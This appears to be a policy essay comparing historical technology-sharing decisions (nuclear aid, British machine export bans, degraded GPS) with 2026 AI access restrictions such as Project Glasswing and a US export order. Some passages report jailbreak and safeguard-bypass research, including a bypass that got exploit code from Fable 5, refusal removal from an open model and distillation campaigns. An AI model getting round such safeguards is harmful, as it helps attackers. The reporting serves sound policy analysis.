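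Pakistan's exports raise doubts about the finding on money. The engineer A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from the Netherlands and later ran a network that sold Libya a 6,000-centrifuge plant. Carnegie (2010) reports a discussion between Kroenig and the nuclear analyst David Albright, who thought profit largely motivated the network's members. Albright also concluded that Pakistan's government had not approved the transfers to Libya or most of those to Iran, though Kroenig lists Pakistan as a supplier to both. If Albright is right, some of these cases are weak evidence of what governments want and better evidence of how poorly they control the people who hold their secrets. An AI company that decides to exclude outsiders also has to keep its own staff from passing on its secrets.

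The study also leaves out help to countries that already had the bomb. The United States began sharing weapon designs with Britain in 1958, after Britain had tested its own, so the study has no American cases partly because of this exclusion.

Kroenig later tested two explanations of how great powers responded to the spread of nuclear weapons from 1945 to 2000. One was that they opposed it among enemies and tolerated it among friends, and the other was that they opposed it wherever they could use force. Both had some support, but the second had significantly more.

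The United States and the Soviet Union may also have worked together to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons everywhere. Coe, drawing on work with Jane Vaynman, argues that they "colluded" to do so in a review roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars. Companies competing for licence fees find such restraint difficult, but the superpowers had far more at stake, and each could see that a new nuclear state would limit them both.

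### Civilian help in return for restraint

The United States refused to help other countries build nuclear weapons but offered them reactors. President Eisenhower proposed this in his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, and in 1957 governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote civilian nuclear technology and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) quotes a 1957 White House report predicting that American pre-eminence in civilian technology would make other countries more willing to accept inspections.

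By the mid-1960s France and China had also tested bombs. Dalton (2026), in *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, describes how the tests upset the assumption that only a few countries could acquire nuclear weapons and set off contentious debates in Washington. The outcome was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. *At What Cost Perfection?* describes what countries without nuclear weapons wanted in return for forgoing them. They wanted the five recognised nuclear powers to share peaceful nuclear technology, agree to a test ban and eventually disarm. They would accept unequal treatment over weapons, but not over civilian technology as well.

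The nuclear powers gave other countries reactors and training in exchange for a reduced threat. Stafford and Trager generalise this bargain in their model of sharing discoveries. They call the treaty remarkably successful, since about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have. Alliances may explain part of that, because a country under American protection has less need of its own bomb. The treaty's effect is also hard to separate from the wishes of its members, since a government that doesn't want a bomb gives up little by signing. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* questions whether statistics can measure that effect at all.

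*Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries mostly helped their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies helped other democracies. It found very little support for explanations based on norms and non-proliferation, so suppliers don't seem to have given civilian help mainly as a reward for restraint. Even reactors went largely where one would expect from Kroenig's common-enemy finding.

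### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. Its programme had used a Canadian reactor and American heavy water, both supplied under agreements that limited them to peaceful uses (Hibbs 2021). *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) argues that India's case fits a general pattern. Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to finish it, especially if they faced security threats. This held even for help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists, and Fuhrmann concludes that no kind of nuclear assistance is proliferation-proof.

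Four critics replied to the article in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). At the Carnegie event, Kroenig said that help with weapon designs or enrichment posed a greater threat than help with a light-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor. Gartzke and Kroenig introduce a 2014 study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow that links technical aid from the IAEA itself to a higher risk of proliferation.

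Miller disagrees, at least about nuclear power stations. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had a power reactor running or under construction and never pursued nuclear weapons. Only five other countries started an energy programme before a weapons programme, and only Argentina had a reactor running when its weapons programme began. The table gives Miller's figures for 1954 to 2000. It counts each country once per year, so multiplying the country-years by the annual chance gives the approximate number of weapons programmes.

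| Country's situation | Country-years | Annual chance of starting a weapons programme | Programmes started |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor running | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| Power reactor running | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| None running or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |
| One running or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |

Countries with energy programmes look more likely to start weapons programmes if reactors under construction are counted, and slightly less likely if they are not. Neither difference is statistically significant. There are so few weapons programmes that one more or one fewer changes the rates noticeably. If one of the four countries in the last row had not started a programme, that row's rate would fall from 0.51% to 0.38%. Miller also found no significant link in models that account for wealth, industry and security threats.

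Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they count different things. Fuhrmann counts agreements, including those for training and research reactors. More than 20 countries signed agreements on nuclear power without starting to build a plant. Miller counts only power reactors. This excludes the clearest case of civilian help leading to a bomb, because the Canadian reactor that India used was a research reactor. Together, the studies suggest that teaching people how to build nuclear facilities was riskier than selling them a power station.

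Miller argues that nuclear power stations might even make a country less likely to build weapons, because they attract inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies and make sanctions more painful. In 2017, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for light-water reactors. Most of the others would have trouble meeting their electricity needs if their suppliers cut them off. Importing fuel is therefore like having hosted access to an AI model, whereas owning an enrichment plant is more like having a copy of the weights.

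Suppliers had to insist on these restraints. India's test led the main exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the United States began requiring its customers to accept inspections at all their nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied, and the group adopted the same rule in 1992. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries*, some members of Congress have since wanted to make buyers give up enrichment and reprocessing altogether. Such terms work only if suppliers stick to them. Miller cites studies in which competition led suppliers to undercut one another's export standards, as the theory of licensing would predict.

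### Britain's ban on exporting machines

Nuclear technology is an extreme case because the threat term can outweigh all the others. Britain's textile machines threatened nobody's survival, and the argument over sharing them was mostly about money. In 1719 Parliament made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for foreign employers. In 1774 it banned the export of tools and machines for making cotton and linen, and in 1781 it extended the ban to models and plans.

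The knowledge left Britain anyway, mostly in people's heads. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789 and built spinning machines from memory in Rhode Island the next year. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was building spinning machines in Verviers, now in Belgium, by about 1800, and his family's works later sold machines across Europe. The Boston merchant Francis Cabot Lowell toured British mills before the War of 1812 and learned enough about the power loom to have one built when he got home. Smugglers also shipped machines in parts, under false labels.

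Cotton manufacturers wanted to keep the ban on exporting machinery because foreign mills with British machines would compete with them. Many belonged to the Manchester Chamber of Commerce, which campaigned for free trade in corn but not in machinery. Machine makers wanted the ban lifted so they could take foreign orders, and Joseph Hume and other free traders in Parliament supported them. Machine makers had hardly existed as a separate group in 1774, because many mills built their own machines, but by the 1820s specialist firms employed thousands of people.

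Parliament removed the restrictions in stages, starting with the ban on emigration in 1824. From 1825 the Board of Trade licensed the export of many machines, though generally not the main ones for spinning. Exporters could ship the machine tools for making a spinning machine more easily than the spinning machine itself. In 1841 a parliamentary committee recommended repealing the remaining restrictions, and in 1843 William Gladstone, at the Board of Trade, got the repeal through Parliament.

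Two terms in the rule had changed. Fees had grown along with the machine-making industry, and a ban protected less profit because foreigners had other suppliers. Suppose exporting a machine earned its maker £200, and a foreign mill using it cost British cotton firms £500 in lost sales. If the mill could not get a similar machine elsewhere, Britain would lose £300 by exporting it. But if there was a 70% chance that the mill would otherwise buy one in Belgium, the export would add only £150 to the expected loss, and Britain would gain £50 on average. Britain would break even if that chance were 60%. Cotton firms would still oppose the export, since they bore the loss and received none of the £200.

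Imitation did hurt Britain's cotton industry, but slowly. British firms such as Platt Brothers of Oldham equipped mills in Russia, India and Japan, and some of those mills eventually took markets from Lancashire. Yet British cotton output kept growing until just before the First World War, 70 years after repeal. An AI holder could not count on such a long delay, because a company with suitable chips can run downloaded weights the same day, while a spinning mill needed buildings, mechanics and trained workers before it could compete.

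It is unclear how much the ban delayed anyone. Slater's mill opened about two decades after Richard Arkwright patented the machine it copied, but America also had expensive labour, little capital and a war of independence during those years.

### Ending the degraded GPS signal

Unlike Britain, which tried to keep a technology at home, the United States shared the Global Positioning System (GPS) with the world but deliberately made the civilian version worse. GPS satellites broadcast time signals, and a receiver works out its position from how long the signals take to arrive. Until 2000 the Air Force added small errors to the civilian signal, a practice called Selective Availability, while military receivers had keys to remove them. Radio waves travel about 30 metres in a ten-millionth of a second, so even tiny timing errors could put a civilian receiver off by up to about 100 metres.

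The deliberate errors in the civilian GPS signal inconvenienced honest users more than capable opponents. A receiver at a known location can measure the error and broadcast a correction to others nearby, which improves their accuracy to within a few metres. The US Coast Guard ran a network of such stations for ships in the 1990s, so one part of the government was paying to correct errors that another part had introduced. Any serious army could have set up a similar network. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, the United States turned the errors off because it was short of military receivers and its troops were relying on commercial ones. The GPS errors are a precedent for Commey's argument that withholding an AI model may delay defenders more than attackers.

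In 1996 President Clinton promised to stop degrading the civilian GPS signal within ten years, and the degradation ended on the night of 1 May 2000. Civilian accuracy immediately improved roughly tenfold. Two days later a man in Oregon hid a bucket in the woods and posted its coordinates online, which started geocaching. Car navigation became much more reliable because receivers could now usually identify which of two parallel streets a car was on. Later, phone makers put GPS chips in ordinary phones, and app developers built taxi and delivery services around them. A 2019 study by the research institute RTI International estimated that GPS had brought the American private sector about $1.4 trillion in benefits since the 1980s, most of it after 2010. That estimate compares having GPS with not having it, so only an unknown share of the benefits is due to the 2000 decision.

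Of the six terms, the network gains grew most, because a more accurate signal was worth building products on. The government charged no fees before or after the signal improved, though it collected taxes from the firms that used it. The compute term was zero throughout, because GPS receivers only receive the signal, and adding users doesn't reduce what is available to others. Every request to an AI model, however, uses chip time. This difference is the biggest reason not to treat GPS as a precedent for free access to AI.

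The added threat had also fallen. When it announced the change, the White House said the military had shown it could deny the signal in a particular region. The satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away and their signals are faint at ground level, so a transmitter near a battlefield can jam the civilian signal while American forces use encrypted signals on other frequencies. The United States could therefore share the signal with nearly everyone and still deny it to an enemy in a combat zone.

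Washington also hoped that a better free signal would give other countries less reason to build their own systems. In 2007 it made its promise more believable by announcing that it would buy new satellites without the ability to degrade the civilian signal. Europe, Russia and China all now run their own global systems anyway, partly because they can't fully rely on a signal that the United States can jam in a crisis. The signal Europe originally proposed for its system, Galileo, overlapped with a new American military signal, so the United States could not have jammed Galileo without disrupting its own forces. Europe agreed to change the signal in 2004, after several years of negotiation.

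Britain and the United States both chose openness without a court order like the one that made the Bell System license its patents, and both did well afterwards. Two successes can't show how often openness benefits the country that chooses it. A fair sample would also include technologies that governments have kept to themselves for decades, such as methods for making submarines quiet, but most of the records needed to judge whether secrecy helped those governments are still secret.

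## What AI companies have released and withheld

AI companies have moved between secrecy and openness much faster than governments did with textile machines or GPS. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible English, but published only the smallest version, about a twelfth the size of the largest, saying that people could use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the largest in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no AI product to sell at the time, so it lost little by waiting, and the announcement brought it a lot of attention. Commey treats this staged release as the standard example of a developer using delay as a policy tool.

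OpenAI switched to hosted access with GPT-3 in 2020. It said it could respond to misuse more easily if the model stayed on its own computers, that most customers couldn't run such a large model themselves, and that fees would pay for more research. Safety and profit favoured the same decision, as they often have since, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

Meta let outsiders download its Llama 2 model in 2023. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said that selling access to models was not Meta's business. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it loses few sales by giving a model away, and doing so lowers the price its rivals can charge for theirs. But the licence required any company that already had more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, which let Meta refuse its largest competitors while including ordinary users and small competitors.

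Meta, Google and Nvidia still publish open-weight models, although Google also sells hosted access to its Gemini models. In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, finds that these American open models lag behind Chinese ones in coding and in work as agents.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organisations it had selected. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic said that the model had already found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and that it wanted to give defenders a head start.

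The programme probably earned little at first. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but it set aside up to $100 million in free credits. If it spread these evenly over the roughly 200 organisations it had admitted by June, each would get about $500,000. Anthropic was more likely to benefit commercially from publicity and closer ties with some of the world's largest software companies.

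The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model's 244-page model card, a document on its abilities and risks, was the first that Anthropic had published without selling the model. A Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026), describes worldwide shock at the model's ability to find flaws.

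On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The first partners had by then found over 10,000 serious flaws, and checking, reporting and patching them had become the slow part of the work. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need such tools. The project's roughly two hundred partners are a tiny share of that number, but when one of them, such as Microsoft, fixes a flaw, the fix protects everyone who installs the update.

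Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, but one arrived sooner. A joint report on Chinese AI by the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China describes a September test by an American AI developer. In that test, the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview.

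The first Glasswing partners therefore had a lead of about five months, and those admitted in June had about three. At the rate in Commey's baseline, about 65% of the first group and 46% of the second would have put protection in place before Zhipu's release.

### One model in two versions

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. At the launch, Anthropic said that separate AI systems check requests to Fable 5. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

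Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It had described the difficulty as making safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable 5's safeguards gave up precision by sending most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to the older model. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats the safeguards, in more than 1,000 hours, although Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one. The timing could also suggest commercial pressure. Reuters noted that a wider release might extend the momentum behind Anthropic's $965 billion valuation as both it and OpenAI prepared to go public.

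A US export-control order interrupted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic later restored Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. The first approval covered more than 100 institutions, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Anthropic has since changed Fable's biology safeguards so that they block far fewer harmless requests, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*.

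By December 2026 the restricted version was Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that access now depends on an application instead of an invitation. Security teams apply through one verification programme and life scientists through another. The price has fallen to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of April's. The public loses little outside the restricted fields. On one test of scientific research, the public model, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic also uses Mythos 5.2 in Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests patches, so it can sell the model's defensive work without giving customers unrestricted use of the model.

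OpenAI now divides access in a similar way. It gave one new model a limited release on 26 June. On 1 September it said it would soon release Astra to the public but would at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. It gave as its reason that Astra had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to show investors fast growth while assuring governments that their models are safe. Releasing most of a model's abilities widely and a few narrowly helps with both. Since 2025 OpenAI has also asked organisations to verify their identity with a government document before they use some of its advanced models, which makes misuse and distillation easier to trace.

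When Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the same abilities, neither loses many customers to the other. If Anthropic refused to give a firm unrestricted help with hacking, the firm could not simply buy it from OpenAI. These shared restrictions weaken the pressure to license that Arora and Fosfuri describe.

### Unreleased models and unpublished findings

Both companies also have models that no outsider can use. Scarce chips can make withholding a model profitable, but every developer also has to test a model before releasing it, so an unreleased model is weak evidence of hoarding. Better evidence would be how long staff had used the model for ordinary research after testing ended, but outsiders can see little of this. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) also reports that METR, an outside evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice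 as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A company can also withhold what a model discovers. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

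The companies say their secrecy is meant to give defenders time. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Until then, secrecy also protects them. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If Goldwasser is right, secrecy gives defenders limited time, and its value depends on how many systems their owners replace before someone else finds the same weaknesses.

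In July, by contrast, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so safety is a convincing explanation for why Anthropic published these results and withheld the later ones. Showing off a mathematical discovery presumably had similar competitive value in both cases.

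### Customers that companies refuse

Companies also exclude customers because of who owns them or what they plan to build. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing models. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding-tool company that OpenAI was reportedly trying to buy. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to save it for lasting customers. Both competition and scarcity could therefore explain the decision.

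In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to any company more than half owned by firms based in China or in other countries it does not serve, even if the company itself operated elsewhere. It argued that such companies might have to share data with their governments, support military projects or use distillation to build competing models. Anthropic put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. Accepting that loss supports the view that its stated concerns were sincere, though the ban also withheld its models from possible rivals that might have copied them.

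Ownership rules stop honest customers more reliably than they stop people who copy models. Bot Mutiny reports that three American security agencies assessed in September 2026 that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American models. According to the House chairs, major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks that hid where requests came from. Fable 5's safeguards instead look for signs of distillation in the requests themselves. Anthropic says it wants to prevent others from releasing near-frontier abilities without safeguards, but blocking distillation also protects its sales.

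### Chinese open weights as an outside option

A customer that can't get or doesn't want to pay for an American model can often download a Chinese one. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the House report, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading open-model site over the preceding year. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking the chairs reviewed, behind six Chinese models.

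Large American companies already use these models. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. Each day, one helps with about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) also reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It said it could take six months to replace one of these models but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately.

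Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, built Composer 2 on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Now that Anysphere can build on downloaded weights, Anthropic and OpenAI would protect less of their profit by refusing to supply it with their own models.

OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to models from many developers. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that it handled 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November, up from about 7 trillion in a similar week a year earlier. Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total. The other three were American and handled 19 trillion. These figures greatly understate the use of American models because they leave out requests that customers send directly to developers. They also measure tokens rather than revenue, and Yicai Global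 notes that Chinese developers have had trouble turning traffic into revenue.

An open model limits what a holder can charge for tasks that both models do well. Suppose answering a support request is worth 10 cents to a customer with the holder's model and 9 cents with an open model that costs 1 cent to run. The customer gains 8 cents by using the open model, so the holder can charge at most 2 cents. But if a programming task is worth $50 with the holder's model and $20 with an open model that costs $1 to run, the holder can charge up to $31. This would explain why Brookings, comparing American and Chinese strategies, finds that closed American models earn far more direct revenue while open Chinese ones attract developers who care about cost.

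Chinese developers have their own reasons to give models away. Users run the models on their own chips, so a developer short of compute gives up almost none by including them. *Two Loops* (2026), a study by the US congressional commission USCC, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption improves the models, which leads to more adoption. Takshashila counts over 200,000 models built from Alibaba's Qwen. This resembles an indirect network effect, though it's unclear how much of the value Alibaba can collect.

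The House chairs believe the Chinese government plans to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. They write that state funds and subsidised compute help leading developers survive heavy losses. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a security expert who expects businesses to ignore the risks to save money. The chairs have an interest in stressing the danger, because they want Congress to support American open models and bar Chinese ones from federal work. But Chinese developers have begun to tighten their terms, and some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The chairs also cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Companies can keep using weights they have already downloaded but can't count on getting the next version.

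Open weights also reduce how much harm an American company can prevent by withholding a model. Restricting Mythos could not have stopped an attack described in the House report. The attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model.

### Safety, scarce compute, marketing or competition

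The table compares how well four possible motives for exclusivity explain particular decisions. A company can have several of these motives at once.

| Decision | Safety | Scarce compute | Marketing | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting Mythos Preview to selected organisations | Fits | Could fit | Could fit | Weak fit, since Google and Microsoft got access |
| Restricting Mythos 5 but selling Fable 5 to everyone | Fits | Poor fit | Could fit | Weak fit |
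| Limiting Fable 5 on subscription plans | Poor fit | Fits | Poor fit | Poor fit |
| Blocking distillation | Could fit | Poor fit | Poor fit | Fits |
| Publishing the HAWK attack but withholding the December findings | Fits | Poor fit | Weak fit | Weak fit |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 make the most useful comparison because they are the same model and both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A shortage of chips can't explain why only some customers got the cybersecurity abilities, since both versions take about the same compute to run. A company selling exclusivity would also have charged more for the restricted version.

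A shortage of capacity does explain how Anthropic treated subscribers, who pay a fixed fee however much they use. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for two weeks, then charge separately for it until there was enough capacity. Customers who paid per token could use as much as before. Safety can't explain the difference, because Fable 5 was no more dangerous when subscribers used it.

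The April decision is harder to interpret. Mythos Preview cost customers two and a half times as much as Fable 5 later did, so it may have been too expensive to run for the public. Fable 5 and the new safeguards arrived together in June, so the timing does not show whether expense or safety delayed a public release. If Anthropic had finished the safeguards months earlier and still sold Mythos Preview only to partners, a shortage of compute would be the more likely explanation.

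Marketing is difficult to rule out as a motive, because withholding a model for safety also brings a company publicity. Outsiders can at least check for exaggeration. The people who maintain a program can tell whether a reported flaw is real, so their counts of confirmed flaws would be better evidence than Anthropic's total.

Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic in selling AI, but they also supply it with computing and sell access to its models. OpenAI does neither, and it was not among the named launch partners. A list of rejected applicants, with the reasons for rejection, would show whether competitors have to meet a higher standard.

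If safety is the main reason for a company's restrictions, the company should relax them once attackers can get the same abilities elsewhere. Anyone can now download Zhipu's model, and Bot Mutiny reports that removing most of its refusals cost an estimated $4,400. Yet security teams have to apply for advanced hacking abilities even on Anthropic's cheaper models, such as Sonnet 5.5. Safety could still justify this, because newer models are more capable and many small-time attackers could not set up a large open model. But if criminals start selling easy access to equally capable open models and Anthropic keeps the same restrictions, safety will be a much less convincing explanation.

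## What governments have done with access to AI

A government can overrule a company that wants to sell its AI to outsiders. The US government did so on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners.

### The order of 12 June

That Friday afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the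 law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick's stated reason for the order was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this led the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

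Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the order was about security. However, OpenAI, which was not in that dispute, also had to limit a new model two weeks later.

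The legal basis was also unusual. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence, and cited a rule about military intelligence users in a short list of countries. He also cited a 2018 law's power over emerging technologies, which the Commerce Department had apparently never used. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm analysis, finds some public evidence for the security risk but no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

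It is also unclear whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Fable's users never see the model's weights or source code, and that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, so giving them access amounts to handing over the technology. But its rule on releases to foreigners inside the country exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though experts can sometimes recover the source code from it. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

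Handing over the weights would probably count as a release, so the law is clearest about the form of sharing that a government can't reverse. The government could withdraw Fable 5 worldwide within hours only because Anthropic had kept it on hosted access, which lets a government shut off a model just as the company can.

### How access returned

G7 leaders met in France three days after the order. President Emmanuel Macron strongly urged the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself, and warned that American AI companies could lose value if they abruptly switched off access (Newsday, 2026). Diplomats discussed exempting "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*). At the time, no European bank had access to Mythos.

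Britain asked for its own exemption from the restrictions. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a source who saw "zero chance" of special treatment, and officials who thought the administration was more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone.

Opposition also grew in the United States. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The members asked whether other models, including open ones, had the same ability, and whether the Commerce Department had tested them all by the same standard.

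On 26 June the US government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave officials details of the few partners that would get it, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

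| Group | 12–26 June | 26–30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved American organisations | Neither model | Mythos 5 | Both models |
| Other American users | Neither model | Neither model | Fable 5 |
| Ordinary users in allied countries | Neither model | Neither model | Fable 5 |
| Foreign partners in Project Glasswing | Neither model | Neither model | Fable 5, with talks continuing about Mythos 5 |

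Anthropic announced on 1 July that access to both models was back, but a day earlier it had said it was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more partners at home and abroad. By September, Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, was available only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### The security case and the government's gains

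The best argument for the order is that only safeguards kept ordinary users of Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts. The company also accepts that it probably can't make any model impossible to jailbreak. A government that hears of one bypass might reasonably suspect a wider one. If it acts too soon, it can restore access within weeks, but it can't undo a successful attack on a power grid.

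However, this bypass seems to have given attackers almost nothing. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic wanted its product back, but its tests answer the question the House members had asked. If the results are right, attackers already had equally good alternatives, and excluding them from Fable 5 prevented very little harm.

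Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. It reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when pressed on who had made the assessment, he pointed to CAISI. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a safeguard can be strong and still leave too much risk, but the government has not published an assessment that would show whether they do.

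In return for the government lifting the order, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and help develop standards for future models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and compute for testing them.

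The government also gained leverage over other developers. Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a voluntary system by executive order, in which companies could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that the executive order explicitly barred mandatory licensing. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they don't use the voluntary system. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 suggests that, after one company had lost its main product overnight, a request was enough to make another hold back a release.

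### What exclusion cost

Anthropic lost sales of its best public model for more than two weeks. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists government action among the risks to its revenue and reputation. But customers don't seem to have left in large numbers, since Anthropic's total revenue grew strongly in the third quarter, which began as access returned. That total combines American and foreign customers, however, and demand was growing fast enough to hide many departures.

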